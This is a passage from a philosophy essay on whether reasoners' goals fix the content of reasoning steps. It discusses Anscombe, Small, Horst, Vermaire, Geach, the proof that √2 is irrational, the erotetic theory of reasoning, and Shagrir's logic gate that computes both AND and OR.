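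The second step fails if the goal is represented inside the mechanism. In GPS, the stored description of the goal is one of the physical states that produce the first move. If we replace "tower on C" with "tower on B", the program moves disk 1 to B instead. So the computer's internal state is sufficient for the move to C, but the move still depends on the goal. The same could be true of the man if his desire for the hat is a brain state or depends on one. Without that desire, his brain would be in a different state, which might not make him climb the ladder.

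Alvin Goldman makes a more general reply along these lines in *The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose* (1969). Two conditions can both be sufficient for one action if laws connect them so that a person doesn't have one without the other. Similarly, the motion of the molecules in hot water is sufficient to scald a hand, but it doesn't follow that the water would have scalded the hand if it had been cold, because the molecules in cold water don't move that way.

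Malcolm has another argument against combining the two kinds of explanation. He thinks part of what "wanting" means is that people who want something, and believe an action is needed to get it, will tend to take that action. Laws about neurons hold only as a matter of fact, so he concludes that the connection between wanting and acting can't rest on them. This doesn't seem to follow. Part of what "poison" means is that poisons tend to harm those who take them, but chemistry still explains how arsenic does so.

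In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Daniel Dennett defends compatibility in a different way. We can predict a chess computer from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational player with goals and beliefs. Dennett calls these approaches *stances* and argues that success with one doesn't exclude the others. An engineer who traces every current in the computer hasn't shown that we were wrong to say the computer moved its queen to avoid losing it.

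This reply covers more cases than an appeal to stored goals, because we can predict a system by treating it as a player even if it contains no explicit statement of what it is trying to do. But the reply explains less about causes. Malcolm asked whether the want makes a difference to the movement, and we don't answer him directly by showing that we can predict the movement by mentioning the want. For GPS, we can answer him directly by changing the stored goal and watching the move change.

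Bogdan (1994), in *Grounds for Cognition*, reconciles purposes with mechanisms by using them to explain different things. A skunk's chemicals explain how its smell arises, while selection explains why skunks have the smell. Bogdan explains cognition in the same way, moving from the task to a program that performs it and then to a mechanism that runs the program. On this account, the skunk doesn't have to represent a goal. The purpose explains why the mechanism exists, but not which of its states produced the smell on a particular occasion.

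If Taylor or Malcolm were right, anyone who accepted a complete mechanistic account of thinking would have to give up the selection claim and the strong claim, because there would be no goals to affect the content of a step. The replies allow for goals, but they don't show that goals give steps their content. In GPS, a goal can be real without changing what "disk 1 is on C" means.

The represented goal also needs its own content, as the tiler's intention to count tiles does. In GPS, the programmers settled which peg "C" stands for. Malcolm's man has no programmer, so something else must make one of his brain states a desire for his hat.

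## Anscombe's farmer: the same premises used to believe and to act

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe distinguished goals from premises in human reasoning, much as the General Problem Solver separates its goal from its description of the disks. In her book *Intention* (1957), she imagines someone who thinks, "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there." She counts the thought about the cows as a premise, but not the person's desire for a cow.

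The premise that the Hereford market has good Jersey cows gives a farmer a reason to go there only if she wants one, or wants something else that going would help her get. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small 2022) points out that a farmer who wanted to ruin the farm might avoid Hereford on the same grounds. Someone with no interest in buying cattle might only conclude that the local breeders are good at their work. All three are right about the market if it has good Jersey cows and wrong if it doesn't. Their different ends affect how they use the premise, but don't seem to change what it is about.

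### Why the desire is not a premise

Anscombe rejects a longer version of the reasoning, which starts with the premise "I want a Jersey cow". She agrees that we have to know the farmer's end before we can say what the farmer should conclude. But a desire that appears among the premises is just one more fact, and the same fact can support different actions for people with different ends. In an example Anscombe credits to the philosopher Anselm Müller, a woman consults a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. She reasons from the fact that she has this desire, but she acts on her desire to be rid of the trouble. Likewise, a farmer trying to save money might treat her desire for another cow as a reason to stay at home.

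Keeping the end out of the premises fits the role claim but doesn't establish it, because something can affect what a premise means without being a premise. If the farmer thinks "The market here is better", her location helps determine which market she means, although she doesn't reason from any premise about her location. Her end might similarly affect what a premise means.

### Anscombe's two positions

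In *Intention*, Anscombe argued that practical reasoning has its own form and is not just ordinary reasoning with a conclusion such as "I ought to do such-and-such". Ordinary, or *theoretical*, reasoning ends in a belief, and its premises are supposed to show that the belief is true, whereas practical reasoning ends in an action, and its premises show what good the action would do.

One of Anscombe's examples is a man over sixty who thinks that vitamin X is good for men of his age, that pigs' tripes are full of it, and that there are some tripes in front of him. He takes some. His premises don't prove that he will take any, or even that he should, since he might be full or have already taken a vitamin pill. Anscombe still counted this as reasoning, but of another type.

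She returned to the subject in her 1974 essay "Practical Inference". By then Anthony Kenny had proposed a special logic for practical reasoning, which reverses ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, "I'll drive to work" entails "I'll drive to work or take the train". So in Kenny's logic, someone who aims to drive or take the train may infer a plan to drive. Anscombe objected that if the special logic is only the ordinary one in reverse, we don't need it. Kenny later agreed that it might be misleading to speak of two logics.

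In Anscombe's own example, certain substances will feed plants if they are in the soil, and plants fed with them will grow spectacularly. A gardener who wants spectacular growth reasons back from that goal to putting the substances in the soil. An observer who finds the substances there reasons forward to the prediction that the plants will grow. Both rely on the same propositions, connected in the same way. Anscombe concludes that practical and theoretical reasoning differ mainly in "the service to which these considerations get put". She also makes amends to Aristotle, whom she had blamed for treating the two as the same.

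This is the role claim, at least for the propositions that link the soil to the growth. If the substances turn out useless, the gardener and the observer are wrong about the same thing. Their purposes affect the direction of the reasoning and the force of its parts, because the gardener aims at the growth and the observer predicts it.

Readers disagree about how far Anscombe changed her mind. Small notes that some find a single position in both works. In the essay she still allows that practical inference has its own "form", if that means only that the mood and order of the elements change. Her remark that the considerations and their logical relations are the same whether they are used to believe or to act matters more for the question about content.

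People can even follow an inference without believing its premises. Kloosterboer (2022), in *Anscombe's Approach to Rational Capacities*, quotes Anscombe's remark that inference is separable from the attitude of the person making it, and adapts one of Anscombe's examples to illustrate this. One person tells another, "You live in a democracy. If you live in a democracy, you should take responsibility." The listener thinks the second statement is false, because children are an exception, but she can still draw the conclusion.

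The speaker presumably wants to change the listener's behaviour, while the listener may only want to humour him. But she can disagree with his second statement only if they both have the same statement in mind. Logicians similarly rely on content staying the same when they call an argument valid, since a premise whose content changed partway through might no longer support the conclusion.

### Small's reply

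Small agrees with the later Anscombe that practical reasoning is practical because of how it is used. But he thinks this use requires a special kind of premise, so practical and theoretical reasoning differ in form more than she allowed. His argument has roughly five steps.

1. Practical reasoning is for achieving an end, so it needs premises that connect the end with means to it.
2. An ordinary conditional, "if I do A, I will do B", doesn't make this connection, because a sufficient condition isn't always a means. If the farmer goes to Hereford whistling, she goes to Hereford, but the whistling brings her no nearer.
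3. Knowing that something is a means isn't enough either, unless the reasoner can use it. Someone may know that cutting the wire to the detonator would disarm a bomb, but be unable to tell which wire that is.
4. So a practical premise has the form "I can do B by doing A". It is a first-person thought, and the reasoner needs skill to have it. In the end she also needs to perceive the particular things she will act on.
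5. The reasoner knows that she is thinking this in order to do B, and this knowledge is part of the thought.

The last step comes from Müller. Suppose the farmer thinks about routes in order to get to Hereford. We can ask what gives her thinking that purpose. If the answer is another piece of practical reasoning, in which she chose to think about routes as a means of getting there, we can ask the same question about that reasoning, and so on without end. Small finds this regress in an early paper of Müller's and in his *Mental Teleology* (1992). Müller avoids the regress by saying that a practical thought includes an awareness of its own purpose. Small concludes that we can't sharply separate the content of a practical premise from how the reasoner uses it.

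Even if all five steps are right, the content of the farmer's original premise stays the same. In Small's terms, the presence of good cows at Hereford is a worldly fact that supports practical premises. He illustrates the difference between such facts and practical premises with Anscombe's example of a student who has to find the centre of a circle. "The centre of a circle is the midpoint of a diameter" is a fact of geometry, while "I can find the centre by bisecting a diameter" is a practical premise. A student who starts wanting to find the centre will also need the practical premise, but her new goal doesn't turn the geometrical thought into a practical one.

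A practical premise can also keep most of its content when the goal changes. Suppose the farmer thinks "I can get a good Jersey cow by going to Hereford" and sets off. The next year she has promised her bank not to buy more cattle, and the same thought leads her to stay at home. In either year, she is wrong if there are no cows for sale there or if she cannot get there.

Small adds that the thought is true only if the farmer knows that she can get a cow this way. This is debatable, since we might tell a stranger "You can get to the market by the back lane" precisely because he doesn't know it. Small would say that the stranger only *could* get there that way if he knew about it, not that he *can*. This condition makes the truth of the thought depend on what the reasoner knows, not on her goal.

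Small takes a better example from Anton Ford. A rock on a path is a rock whatever anyone is doing, but it is an obstacle only because someone is trying to get past. Two people might look at the same rock and think "This is an obstacle", one while walking home and the other while looking for rocks to climb. The walker is right, but the climber seems to be wrong, because their goals differ.

This supports the selection claim. "Obstacle" doesn't specify what the thing obstructs, and the thinker's goal can supply that, as it arguably did for "on the way" in Duncker's tumour problem. But few thoughts leave something for the goal to supply, and neither "This is a rock" nor the thought about the cows does.

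If Müller is right about the fifth step, a new goal changes the content of every practical premise, because each premise includes an awareness of its own purpose. But the change only adds something about the goal, as with James's definition of the "object" of a thought. One could also stop the regress by saying that the awareness accompanies the thought without being part of it.

A person's purpose does more to determine what he is doing than what he is thinking. In *Intention*, a man moves a pump handle up and down, which fills a house's cistern with poisoned water and poisons the people who drink it. He also moves the air around his arm. Kloosterboer explains that, for Anscombe, the order of means and ends determines which descriptions pick out the man's intentional action. He intentionally poisons the household but doesn't intentionally move the air. If he knew nothing about the poison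 and only wanted to supply the house with water, his intentional action would be different, but his belief that the handle works the pump would have the same content.

Small also limits his conclusion to practical reasoning. He accepts that in theoretical reasoning, as philosophers usually understand it, what someone believes at the end is the same whichever premises led to it.

### What gives theoretical reasoning an aim

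The farmer's aim is to get a cow. Many philosophers think that theoretical reasoning also has an aim, which is truth. In *How Reasoning Aims at Truth*, Horst asks what it means for reasoning to have this aim and criticises three answers.

The first is that the reasoner *intends* to believe the truth. To carry out this intention in a given case, she would have to work out whether a particular claim is true given her evidence, which is already reasoning aimed at truth. So the account either explains such reasoning by appealing to more reasoning of the same kind, or starts a regress like Müller's.

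McHugh and Way (2018) propose that reasoners have the aim because of their dispositions. People tend to reason in ways that lead from true beliefs to other true beliefs, and they needn't think about truth to do so. Horst replies that a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water but doesn't aim to. One could add, as John Broome does, that reasoners are prepared to check and correct themselves. But Horst doubts that we can explain checking and correcting without saying that the reasoner is already trying to get at the truth.

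A third view is that people aim at truth by *following rules* that preserve it. According to Horst, the most popular account of rule-following is that people follow a rule when they are disposed to conform to it. If that account is right, the problem about the sugar cube returns. Philosophers have not yet agreed on an alternative.

On Horst's own view, what one aims at must set a standard of success for what one does and explain why one does it. Sugar meets the first condition in a thin sense, because it can dissolve completely or badly, but it fails the second, because something else has to put it in the water. Horst thinks our power to reason is different, because when someone infers one belief from another, the belief that prompts the inference is itself an exercise of that power. He calls the power *self-actualizing*, meaning that it fully explains its own exercises, and concludes that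 reasoning aims at truth because truth is the power's standard of success.

This depends on the claim that believing and reasoning are two exercises of one power. In support, Horst observes that anyone who believes that tomatoes are red should also be able to infer that they are coloured. If someone could not make such inferences, we would doubt that they had the belief.

### An argument that inference has no aim

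Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, thinks the search is mistaken, because people don't aim at truth when they draw an inference. In Vermaire's example, he asks a friend, Winifred, whether she can pick up gin. She remembers that it is Sunday and that the local stores don't sell liquor on Sundays, and infers that she can't buy gin today.

According to the argument, someone who does one thing in order to do another does the first partly because they think it is a way of doing the second. A bidder at an auction, for example, raises a hand partly because they think that doing so is a way of bidding. So if Winifred drew her conclusion in order to believe the truth, she must have drawn it partly because she thought that believing it was a way to believe the truth. But anyone who thinks that believing she can't buy gin is a way to believe the truth already thinks that she can't buy gin.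 Winifred had no opinion about this until she made the inference, so she can't have made it because of that opinion.

We could suppose that some background belief pointed her to the right conclusion. Then she must have formed that belief too, and the same question arises about how. Unless she has infinitely many such beliefs, she formed one of them without aiming at truth.

McHugh and Way could reply that an aim doesn't require a belief about means. Vermaire answers that he is disposed to get drowsy when he inhales chloroform, but isn't aiming at drowsiness when it happens. He also argues against Horst that a self-actualizing power doesn't explain everything either. If someone sees a chipmunk and infers that a mammal is nearby, the chipmunk is part of the explanation.

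Vermaire also thinks that an aim need not fully explain the action taken in pursuit of it. An intention to climb Everest only partly explains a flight to Nepal, yet the traveller is certainly aiming at the summit. But if partial explanation is enough, Horst loses his reason for excluding dispositions. This is a serious problem for him because he treats intention as the main model of having an aim.

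Vermaire accepts that people aim at truth in the activities around an inference, such as asking a question, checking the date or writing out equations. He also allows that natural selection may have given our judgments functions we know nothing about. So he hasn't ruled out that a goal of the whole inquiry, or a function due to selection, affects content. But Winifred's conclusion is about gin, and if he is right, she didn't give it that content by aiming at truth when she drew it.

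### Whether such an aim could fix the content of a step

Suppose Vermaire is wrong and all theoretical reasoning aims at truth. Winifred's beliefs about the day and the stores then serve the same aim as a geometer's belief about the radius of a circle. An aim that all these beliefs share can't explain why one is about Sunday and another is about a circle. This is true whether reasoners have the aim because of an intention, a disposition or a special power. Replacing truth with knowledge or justified belief wouldn't help, because those aims are just as general.

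Giving each step its own rule doesn't fix what the step means either. Suppose the rule is "If you believe that it is Sunday, believe that the stores aren't selling liquor". It mentions Sunday, so we can't say that Winifred followed it until we know which of her states is the belief that it is Sunday. A more general rule, such as the one that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q", avoids this problem because it applies to any subject, but for the same reason it can't distinguish one subject from another.

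Perhaps a general aim still explains why beliefs can be true or false at all, while something more specific explains what each belief is about. Horst's tomato example suggests that this may be the belief's connections to other beliefs. But these connections don't seem to depend on the person's goal, since a tomato's being red implies that it is coloured whether someone is choosing it for a salad or for a still life.

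*Who is a Reasoner?* centres its account on the aim of settling an inquiry. This aim is more specific than truth because different inquiries have different questions. Winifred wants to know whether she can buy gin, and the geometer wants to know the radius. The question could therefore help us tell whole inquiries apart, but not the steps within one, because "It is Sunday" and "Stores here don't sell liquor on Sundays" both help to settle the question about gin. Suppose Winifred later uses the thought that it is Sunday to decide whether to set an alarm. If it is actually Monday, she will be wrong about the day on both occasions.

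An inquiry may seem to have more influence on its steps when the reasoner has no words for them. *Who is a Reasoner?* describes an experiment in which Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds a video of an adult turning on a light panel with her head. The infants tended to copy her if her hands were free, but not if they were occupied. *Who is a Reasoner?* suggests that the infants who copied her reasoned roughly as follows: she used her head, she would have used her hand if she could, so one must use one's head. Their reasoning may have ended in this belief, or in an intention to turn on the light.

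We can't ask infants what they were thinking, so we may have to use their apparent goal to choose between possible reconstructions of their reasoning. But the goal could help us identify their thoughts without giving those thoughts their content. A defender of the selection claim could reply that, for infants, there is no fact about what they thought beyond the best reconstruction. But both groups had the same apparent goal, to turn on the light, so to explain why only one group used their heads, we have to mention what the infants had seen the adult's hands doing.

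## An assumption made in order to be refuted

Anscombe's farmer believes that the Hereford market has good Jersey cows. People also reason from premises they don't believe, sometimes to show that the premises are false. Such cases are a good test of whether goals fix content, because the reasoner's goal is to reject the step itself.

A famous example is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that it doesn't equal any fraction of whole numbers. A fraction is in *lowest terms* if no whole number greater than 1 divides both its top and bottom, so 3/4 is in lowest terms and 6/8 isn't.

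1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers and a/b is in lowest terms.
2. Squaring both sides and multiplying by b² gives a² = 2b². So a² is even.
3. If the square of a whole number is even, the number is even too. So a is even, and we can write it as 2c.
4. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b² is even.
5. By the same rule as in step 3, b is even.
6. So 2 divides both a and b, and a/b isn't in lowest terms. This contradicts step 1.
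7. So √2 doesn't equal any fraction in lowest terms. Since we can reduce every fraction to lowest terms, √2 doesn't equal any fraction at all.

### What the proof supposes and what it denies

To prove that φ is false, one assumes φ and derives an absurdity, as the blog Mathematics and Computation (2010) explains. The letter φ has to stand for the same thing in the assumption and in the conclusion.

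The second half of step 7 shows how strict this requirement is. The contradiction refutes only the claim that √2 equals a fraction in lowest terms. If step 1 were only the assumption that √2 equals some fraction, step 6 would not contradict it, because the top and bottom of a fraction can both be even. The two claims differ only slightly, but connecting them still requires the fact that every fraction can be reduced to lowest terms. If the goal of refuting step 1 changed the step's meaning, the proof would have to account for that difference too.

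It is also hard to say what the new content would be. A mathematician who writes step 1 to reject it believes that √2 is not a fraction, but step 1 can't mean that, because a² = 2b² wouldn't follow from it. And if step 1 meant something else that step 7 doesn't deny, she would have refuted the wrong claim.

A student who thinks that √2 is a fraction might write the same first line to find out which fraction it is. He works through the next five steps, hoping to narrow down a and b, and at step 6 he realises that there are no such numbers. He can go straight on to step 7, although he wrote the earlier lines for a different purpose from the mathematician's. If his purpose had given those lines a different content, he would have to start again.

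### Geach's point about assertion

The British philosopher Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, argues that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone accepts it. He calls this the "Frege point", after Gottlob Frege. His main evidence is the argument form *modus ponens*: if p, then q; p; therefore q. Someone who makes this argument asserts p in the second premise but not in the first. The argument is valid only if p means the same thing in both places. Otherwise it *equivocates*, using the same words in two senses.

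Geach argues against theories that explain a sentence's meaning by the act someone performs in saying it. On one such theory, calling something bad is condemning it, not describing it. He imagines a father who starts from the premise that if something is bad to do, it is also bad to make a younger brother do it. Tormenting the cat is bad, so the father concludes that making the brother torment it is bad too. The father isn't condemning anything in the first premise, yet "bad" has to mean the same thing throughout for the argument to be valid.

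Gilbert Ryle had doubted that the same thing occurs twice in modus ponens. He thought that an "if" clause only specifies a statement and isn't one itself, much as a licence to export bicycles isn't a bicycle. Geach replies that the puzzle comes from the word "statement", which suggests that someone is asserting something. If we speak instead of *propositions*, meaning forms of words that put something forward for consideration, we can say without difficulty that the same proposition occurs first unasserted and then asserted.

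Geach's argument is about force, but we can build a similar one about goals. The purpose of step 1 in the proof is to set up a claim for refutation, while the purpose of step 7 is to establish a theorem. If these purposes fixed the content of the two steps, step 7 would not negate what step 1 supposed, and every argument by contradiction would equivocate.

Defenders of the strong claim can reasonably answer that content comes from the goal of the whole process, and that steps 1 and 7 belong to one proof with one goal. So the argument refutes only the view that each step gets its content from its own immediate purpose.

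This answer doesn't help when one person refutes another. Suppose a tiler's apprentice wants to price a job similar to a finished floor, and says that each row of that floor has fourteen tiles. The tiler replies, "Suppose it does. Then the twelve rows took 168 tiles. But they took 180, so it doesn't." The apprentice's reasoning and the tiler's are separate processes with different goals. If those goals fixed the content of their steps, the tiler would have refuted a claim that the apprentice never made. People who refute a claim usually have a different goal from those who made it, so if the strong claim were true, it would be hard to refute anyone else.

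### One lemma in many proofs

Steps 3 and 5 both rely on the *lemma* (a result proved for use in other proofs) that if n² is even, then n is even. To prove it, we write an odd number as 2k + 1. Its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is also odd, so a number with an even square can't be odd.

The same lemma helps show that if all three sides of a right-angled triangle are whole numbers, the two shorter sides can't both be odd. The square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If both shorter sides were odd, the square of the longest side would therefore leave a remainder of 2. That square would be even, so by the lemma the longest side would be even too. But the square of any even number is divisible by 4, which is a contradiction.

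A tiler could also use the lemma. If he knows that a square floor took an even number of tiles, he can infer that each row has an even number, so he could make half of every row black and half white.

These uses have different goals, and whoever first proved the lemma may not have thought of any of them. A proof establishes only what the lemma meant when it was proved. If each new goal changed what the lemma meant, each use would need a new proof, and nobody thinks that it does.

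The obvious explanation for why a true lemma stays true each time it is used is that its content, a claim about whole numbers, stays the same. If the content changed slightly from use to use, we would still have to explain why the truth of one version guarantees the truth of the next.

A more serious limitation is that the lemma has only what Egan calls mathematical content, so it is not evidence against her view that cognitive content changes when a mechanism serves a new purpose. Ordinary measurements are better evidence. A tiler who measures a kitchen to see how many tiles to order can later use the same figure to check whether a table will fit, without measuring again.

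### Three replies on behalf of goals

The most cautious reply, the role claim, is that the goal fixes only the force and role of each step. This fits Anscombe's remark about the service to which people put considerations, and it is consistent with everything so far. But force and role are different. The student looking for a fraction and the mathematician who wants to refute him both *suppose* step 1, so they give it the same force, but they use it for different ends.

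A more ambitious reply appeals to *inferential-role* theories, on which a sentence's content depends on what people can infer it from and what they can infer from it. If these theories are right, reasoning helps give sentences their content. But the relevant inferences include those in every argument where the sentence could appear. "√2 = a/b" leads to a² = 2b² whatever the reasoner hopes to prove, so no single goal determines its content.

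If instead only the inferences in the current argument counted, the apprentice and the tiler would again mean different things by "Each row has fourteen tiles", because the apprentice uses it to work out a price and the tiler uses it to work out how many tiles the floor took.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore also object to inferential-role theories. If every inference counts towards a sentence's meaning, two people who would draw different conclusions from the sentence mean different things by it. Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, hardly anyone would mean the same as anyone else. If only some inferences count, we need a principled way to say which, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that there is one. The student is an awkward case for the view that every inference counts. Before the proof he would have inferred many things from "√2 is a fraction", and afterwards he would infer only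 that someone has made a mistake, so the proof would have changed the meaning of the sentence it refuted.

Defenders of the theory can answer that content depends on which inferences are correct, not on which ones a person makes. On this view, the student's sentence led to a contradiction all along, even though he hadn't noticed. This seems the better version of the theory, but it gives goals an even smaller role in determining content, because wanting a conclusion doesn't make an inference correct.

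The third reply is more successful. Like "obstacle", words such as "nearby" and "enough" have meanings that depend partly on the goal. A tiler who runs out of grout and has no van might say "There's a builders' merchant nearby" and mean within walking distance. If he is choosing where to rent a workshop, he might mean within half an hour's drive. Different facts would make the sentence false on the two occasions, so this supports the selection claim. Geach allows for such cases, since he says that what is grammatically a single sentence can be different propositions on different occasions.

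Once the assumption's content is settled, however, it has to stay the same for the rest of the argument. Suppose the apprentice says that there are enough tiles in the van. The tiler replies that if there were enough, there would be at least 190, because some always break, but there are only 182. If the apprentice meant enough to cover the floor and the tiler means enough to cover it and replace the broken ones, the tiler hasn't refuted him.

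The goal that settles what "enough" means can be one that the speakers are talking about, rather than the goal of their own reasoning. The tiler is reasoning in order to correct his apprentice, but he means enough to lay the floor. A neighbour who has bet that the tiles will run out means the same, even if she doesn't care whether anyone ever lays the floor. In the grout example, the two goals happen to be the same.

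### How a question affects what people take from a premise

Psychological evidence suggests that a question people have in mind can strongly affect what they conclude from a premise. In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) argue that untrained reasoning basically aims to answer questions. ("Erotetic" means "about questions.") On their theory, people treat some premises as questions and later premises as the strongest possible answers to them.

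In one problem that *Illusory inferences* (Mascarenhas and Koralus, 2015) uses to test the theory, participants learn that a hand of cards contains an ace and a queen, or else a king and a ten. They then learn that there is a king and say what follows, if anything. Most people answer that there is a ten, a mistake that the theory explains. The answer is a fallacy because the hand could contain an ace, a queen and a king but no ten.

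1. The first premise raises the question of which hand it is. The reasoner keeps two alternatives in mind: *ace and queen*, and *king and ten*.
2. The reasoner treats "There is a king" as an answer to this question. Only the second alternative mentions a king, so the reasoner drops the first.
3. The remaining alternative includes a ten, so the reasoner concludes that there is one.

The error is in the second step. The alternative *ace and queen* leaves open whether there is a king. A more careful reasoner would first ask whether there is one, and would split that alternative into *ace, queen and king* and *ace and queen without a king*. "There is a king" would then rule out only *ace and queen without a king*, and the reasoner would see that there might not be a ten. Koralus and Mascarenhas prove that anyone who asks such a question about every simple statement in the premises, before adding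 each premise, will draw only valid conclusions.

Mascarenhas and Koralus gave four problems of this kind to 120 people online. On each, between 90% and 94% drew the fallacious conclusion. On control problems not expected to produce the illusion, only 13% or 14% gave an invalid answer. People also commit the fallacy in problems that don't involve cards. When participants read that every boy or every girl is coming to a party, and that John is coming, about 82% accepted that Bill is coming too.

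The theory predicts that fewer people will make the mistake if they read "There is a king" first, because that premise can't answer a question that hasn't been raised yet. In a second group of 120 people who read the premises in this order, the error rate fell to between 81% and 84%. This supports the theory, but the effect is small compared with the number who still made the mistake. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that these people went back and considered the premises in the other order, but they leave that possibility for later work to examine.

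Even if the theory is right, the question doesn't change the content of "There is a king". In either order, the sentence is false if the hand has no king. Koralus and Mascarenhas say that their interpretations of premises are static, and that order matters only to how people combine them. The order changes which alternatives people still consider after reading the sentence. Their treatment of "if" is a partial exception, because it interprets a conditional by supposing the "if" clause against the background of earlier premises. But that makes the interpretation depend on what the reasoner has already accepted, not on what the reasoner wants to find out.

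Other researchers attribute the mistake to how people understand the first premise. *Reasoning with linguistic alternatives under cognitive load* contrasts the erotetic theory with explanations on which readers take a speaker to mean more than the words strictly say. For example, they might take the first premise to mean that the hand has an ace and a queen but no king or ten, or else a king and a ten but no ace or queen. On that reading, the ten does follow. This would be a difference in content, but it would come from readers' expectations about how people talk. Everyone in the card experiment had the same task, to say what followed, so the results can't show that a different goal would have changed the premise's content.

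Koralus and Mascarenhas also describe a mechanical procedure for supposing something, with counterparts to the first and last steps of the √2 proof. The reasoner opens a separate workspace, labels it with the supposition and adds the supposition to it like any other premise. When the reasoner closes the workspace, they keep two alternatives, that the result of the reasoning holds or that the supposition is false. If the result is a contradiction, the reasoner can eliminate that alternative, which leaves only the denial of the supposition.

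They introduce this procedure for another purpose, to explain how a well-chosen supposition makes a complicated puzzle easier by reducing the number of alternatives to keep in mind. Their system covers only words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", so it can't carry out the arithmetic in the √2 proof. But the label on the workspace records only what the reasoner is supposing and what was established beforehand, not whether the reasoner hopes to refute the supposition. The label would therefore be the same for the mathematician and the student who is still looking for his fraction.

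## A circuit that computes AND or OR

The words and symbols in the proof about √2 already have meanings before the mathematician uses them. Voltages in a circuit are a harder case, because nothing about 3 volts makes it stand for one thing rather than another.

A *logic gate* is a small circuit whose inputs and output each count as 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Real gates work with voltages, so we have to know which voltages count as 1 to say what a gate computes.

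In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), the philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a gate that fits the definitions of both AND and OR. It takes two inputs between 0 and 10 volts. It outputs 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are at least 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and at least 2.5 but less than 5 in every other case.

| | Input 2 below 2.5 V | Input 2 from 2.5 to 5 V | Input 2 from 5 to 10 V |
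|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 below 2.5 V** | below 2.5 V | 2.5 to 5 V | 2.5 to 5 V |
| **Input 1 from 2.5 to 5 V** | 2.5 to 5 V | 2.5 to 5 V | 2.5 to 5 V |
| **Input 1 from 5 to 10 V** | 2.5 to 5 V | 2.5 to 5 V | 5 to 10 V |

If 5 volts and above counts as 1, and anything lower as 0, this is an AND gate:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

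If 2.5 volts and above counts as 1, it is an OR gate:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the inputs are 8 volts and 1 volt, and the output is 3 volts. On both readings, the inputs are 1 and 0, but the output is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Other cutoffs don't work. For example, if 1 started at 7 volts, two 8-volt inputs could give either 0 or 1, since we know only that the output is between 5 and 10 volts.

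Shagrir puts a second gate beside this one, with the same inputs. The second gate outputs 5 to 10 volts if exactly one input is at least 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and 2.5 to 5 otherwise. With the cutoff at 5 volts, the two gates together add their inputs. The first gate supplies the left-hand digit of the answer and the second supplies the right-hand digit, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is 2 in binary. An output of 1 from the first gate is then a carried digit worth 2. With the cutoff at 2.5 volts, both gates compute OR, so 1 and 1 give 11. An output of 1 from the first gate then means only that at least one input is 1.

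Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy of computation*. Shagrir claims that some devices compute more than one function at once, and in his example both functions use the same voltages. His claim is modest compared with John Searle's claim that, under some description, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

The same problem arises in larger circuits. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) explains how, for any circuit of logic gates, one could build a device that implements both that circuit and a different one with the same number of gates. Another gate in the book computes AND whether medium voltages count as 0 or as 1. When both inputs are medium, it computes 0 AND 0 = 0 on one reading and 1 AND 1 = 1 on the other. So we can know which function a gate computes without knowing whether a particular output is 0 or 1.

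### The same gate in a tile saw

Suppose a tiler's saw has two handles, each with a sensor that sends 8 volts when the handle is gripped and nothing otherwise. Both sensors feed Shagrir's first gate. Its output is below 2.5 volts when neither handle is gripped, about 3 volts when one is, and more than 5 volts when both are. If the output drives a motor that starts at 5 volts, the saw runs only when both handles are gripped. If it drives a warning lamp that lights at 2.5 volts, the lamp comes on when at least one handle is gripped.

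When one hand is on, the output is 3 volts in both designs. To the motor's designer, this means that there isn't a hand on both handles, and to the lamp's designer, it means that there is a hand on at least one. These contents differ, because adding a second hand would make only the first false and letting go would make only the second false. But the motor and the lamp also respond to different voltages, so the designs differ in their later mechanism as well as their purpose.

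We can remove that difference. Suppose the output drives a saw's motor, which stays still below 2.5 volts, turns slowly from 2.5 to 5, and turns fast above that. Slow turning won't cut a tile, but either speed will polish one. If the saw is for cutting, slow turning counts the same as standing still, and the gate seems to compute AND. If we change only the purpose, so that the same saw is for polishing, slow turning counts the same as fast turning, and the gate seems to compute OR.

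The circuit is better evidence for the selection claim than words such as "obstacle" and "nearby", because nobody gave its voltages a meaning beforehand. It doesn't support the strong claim, because swapping the two inputs never changes the output. Nobody could use the output to tell which handle a hand is on, however useful that would be.

Even the selection claim can be disputed here. One could reply that 3 volts means "one hand" whatever the saw is for, and that cutters and polishers just care about different consequences of that. The main positions on the indeterminacy of computation differ partly over whether to accept this reply.

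### Shagrir's argument that content decides

Shagrir thinks that what a cognitive system computes depends on the contents of its states. His 2001 argument has four steps.

1. A physical system can implement several patterns of 0s and 1s at the same time, as his gate does.
2. A theory of a cognitive system counts only the pattern that underlies the task the theory is about.
3. So the patterns that the system implements don't settle, on their own, what it computes.
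4. What settles it is some aspect of the content of the system's states.

For the second step, Shagrir imagines two people, Mary and Paul, whose brains work out depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. One of Mary's neurons responds to three ranges of voltage, while the corresponding neuron in Paul responds to two, so her brain also implements a pattern that his doesn't. A theory of vision would still describe both brains the same way. Shagrir argues that if it had to list every pattern in every brain, it might never be able to generalise from one person to another.

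He reaches the fourth step by elimination. The physical properties of the system can't favour one pattern, because they realise all the patterns. The parts that connect the system to the senses matter only for the information they carry. That leaves the things in the environment that correspond to the system's states and any conscious experiences that accompany those states, which are what we associate with content.

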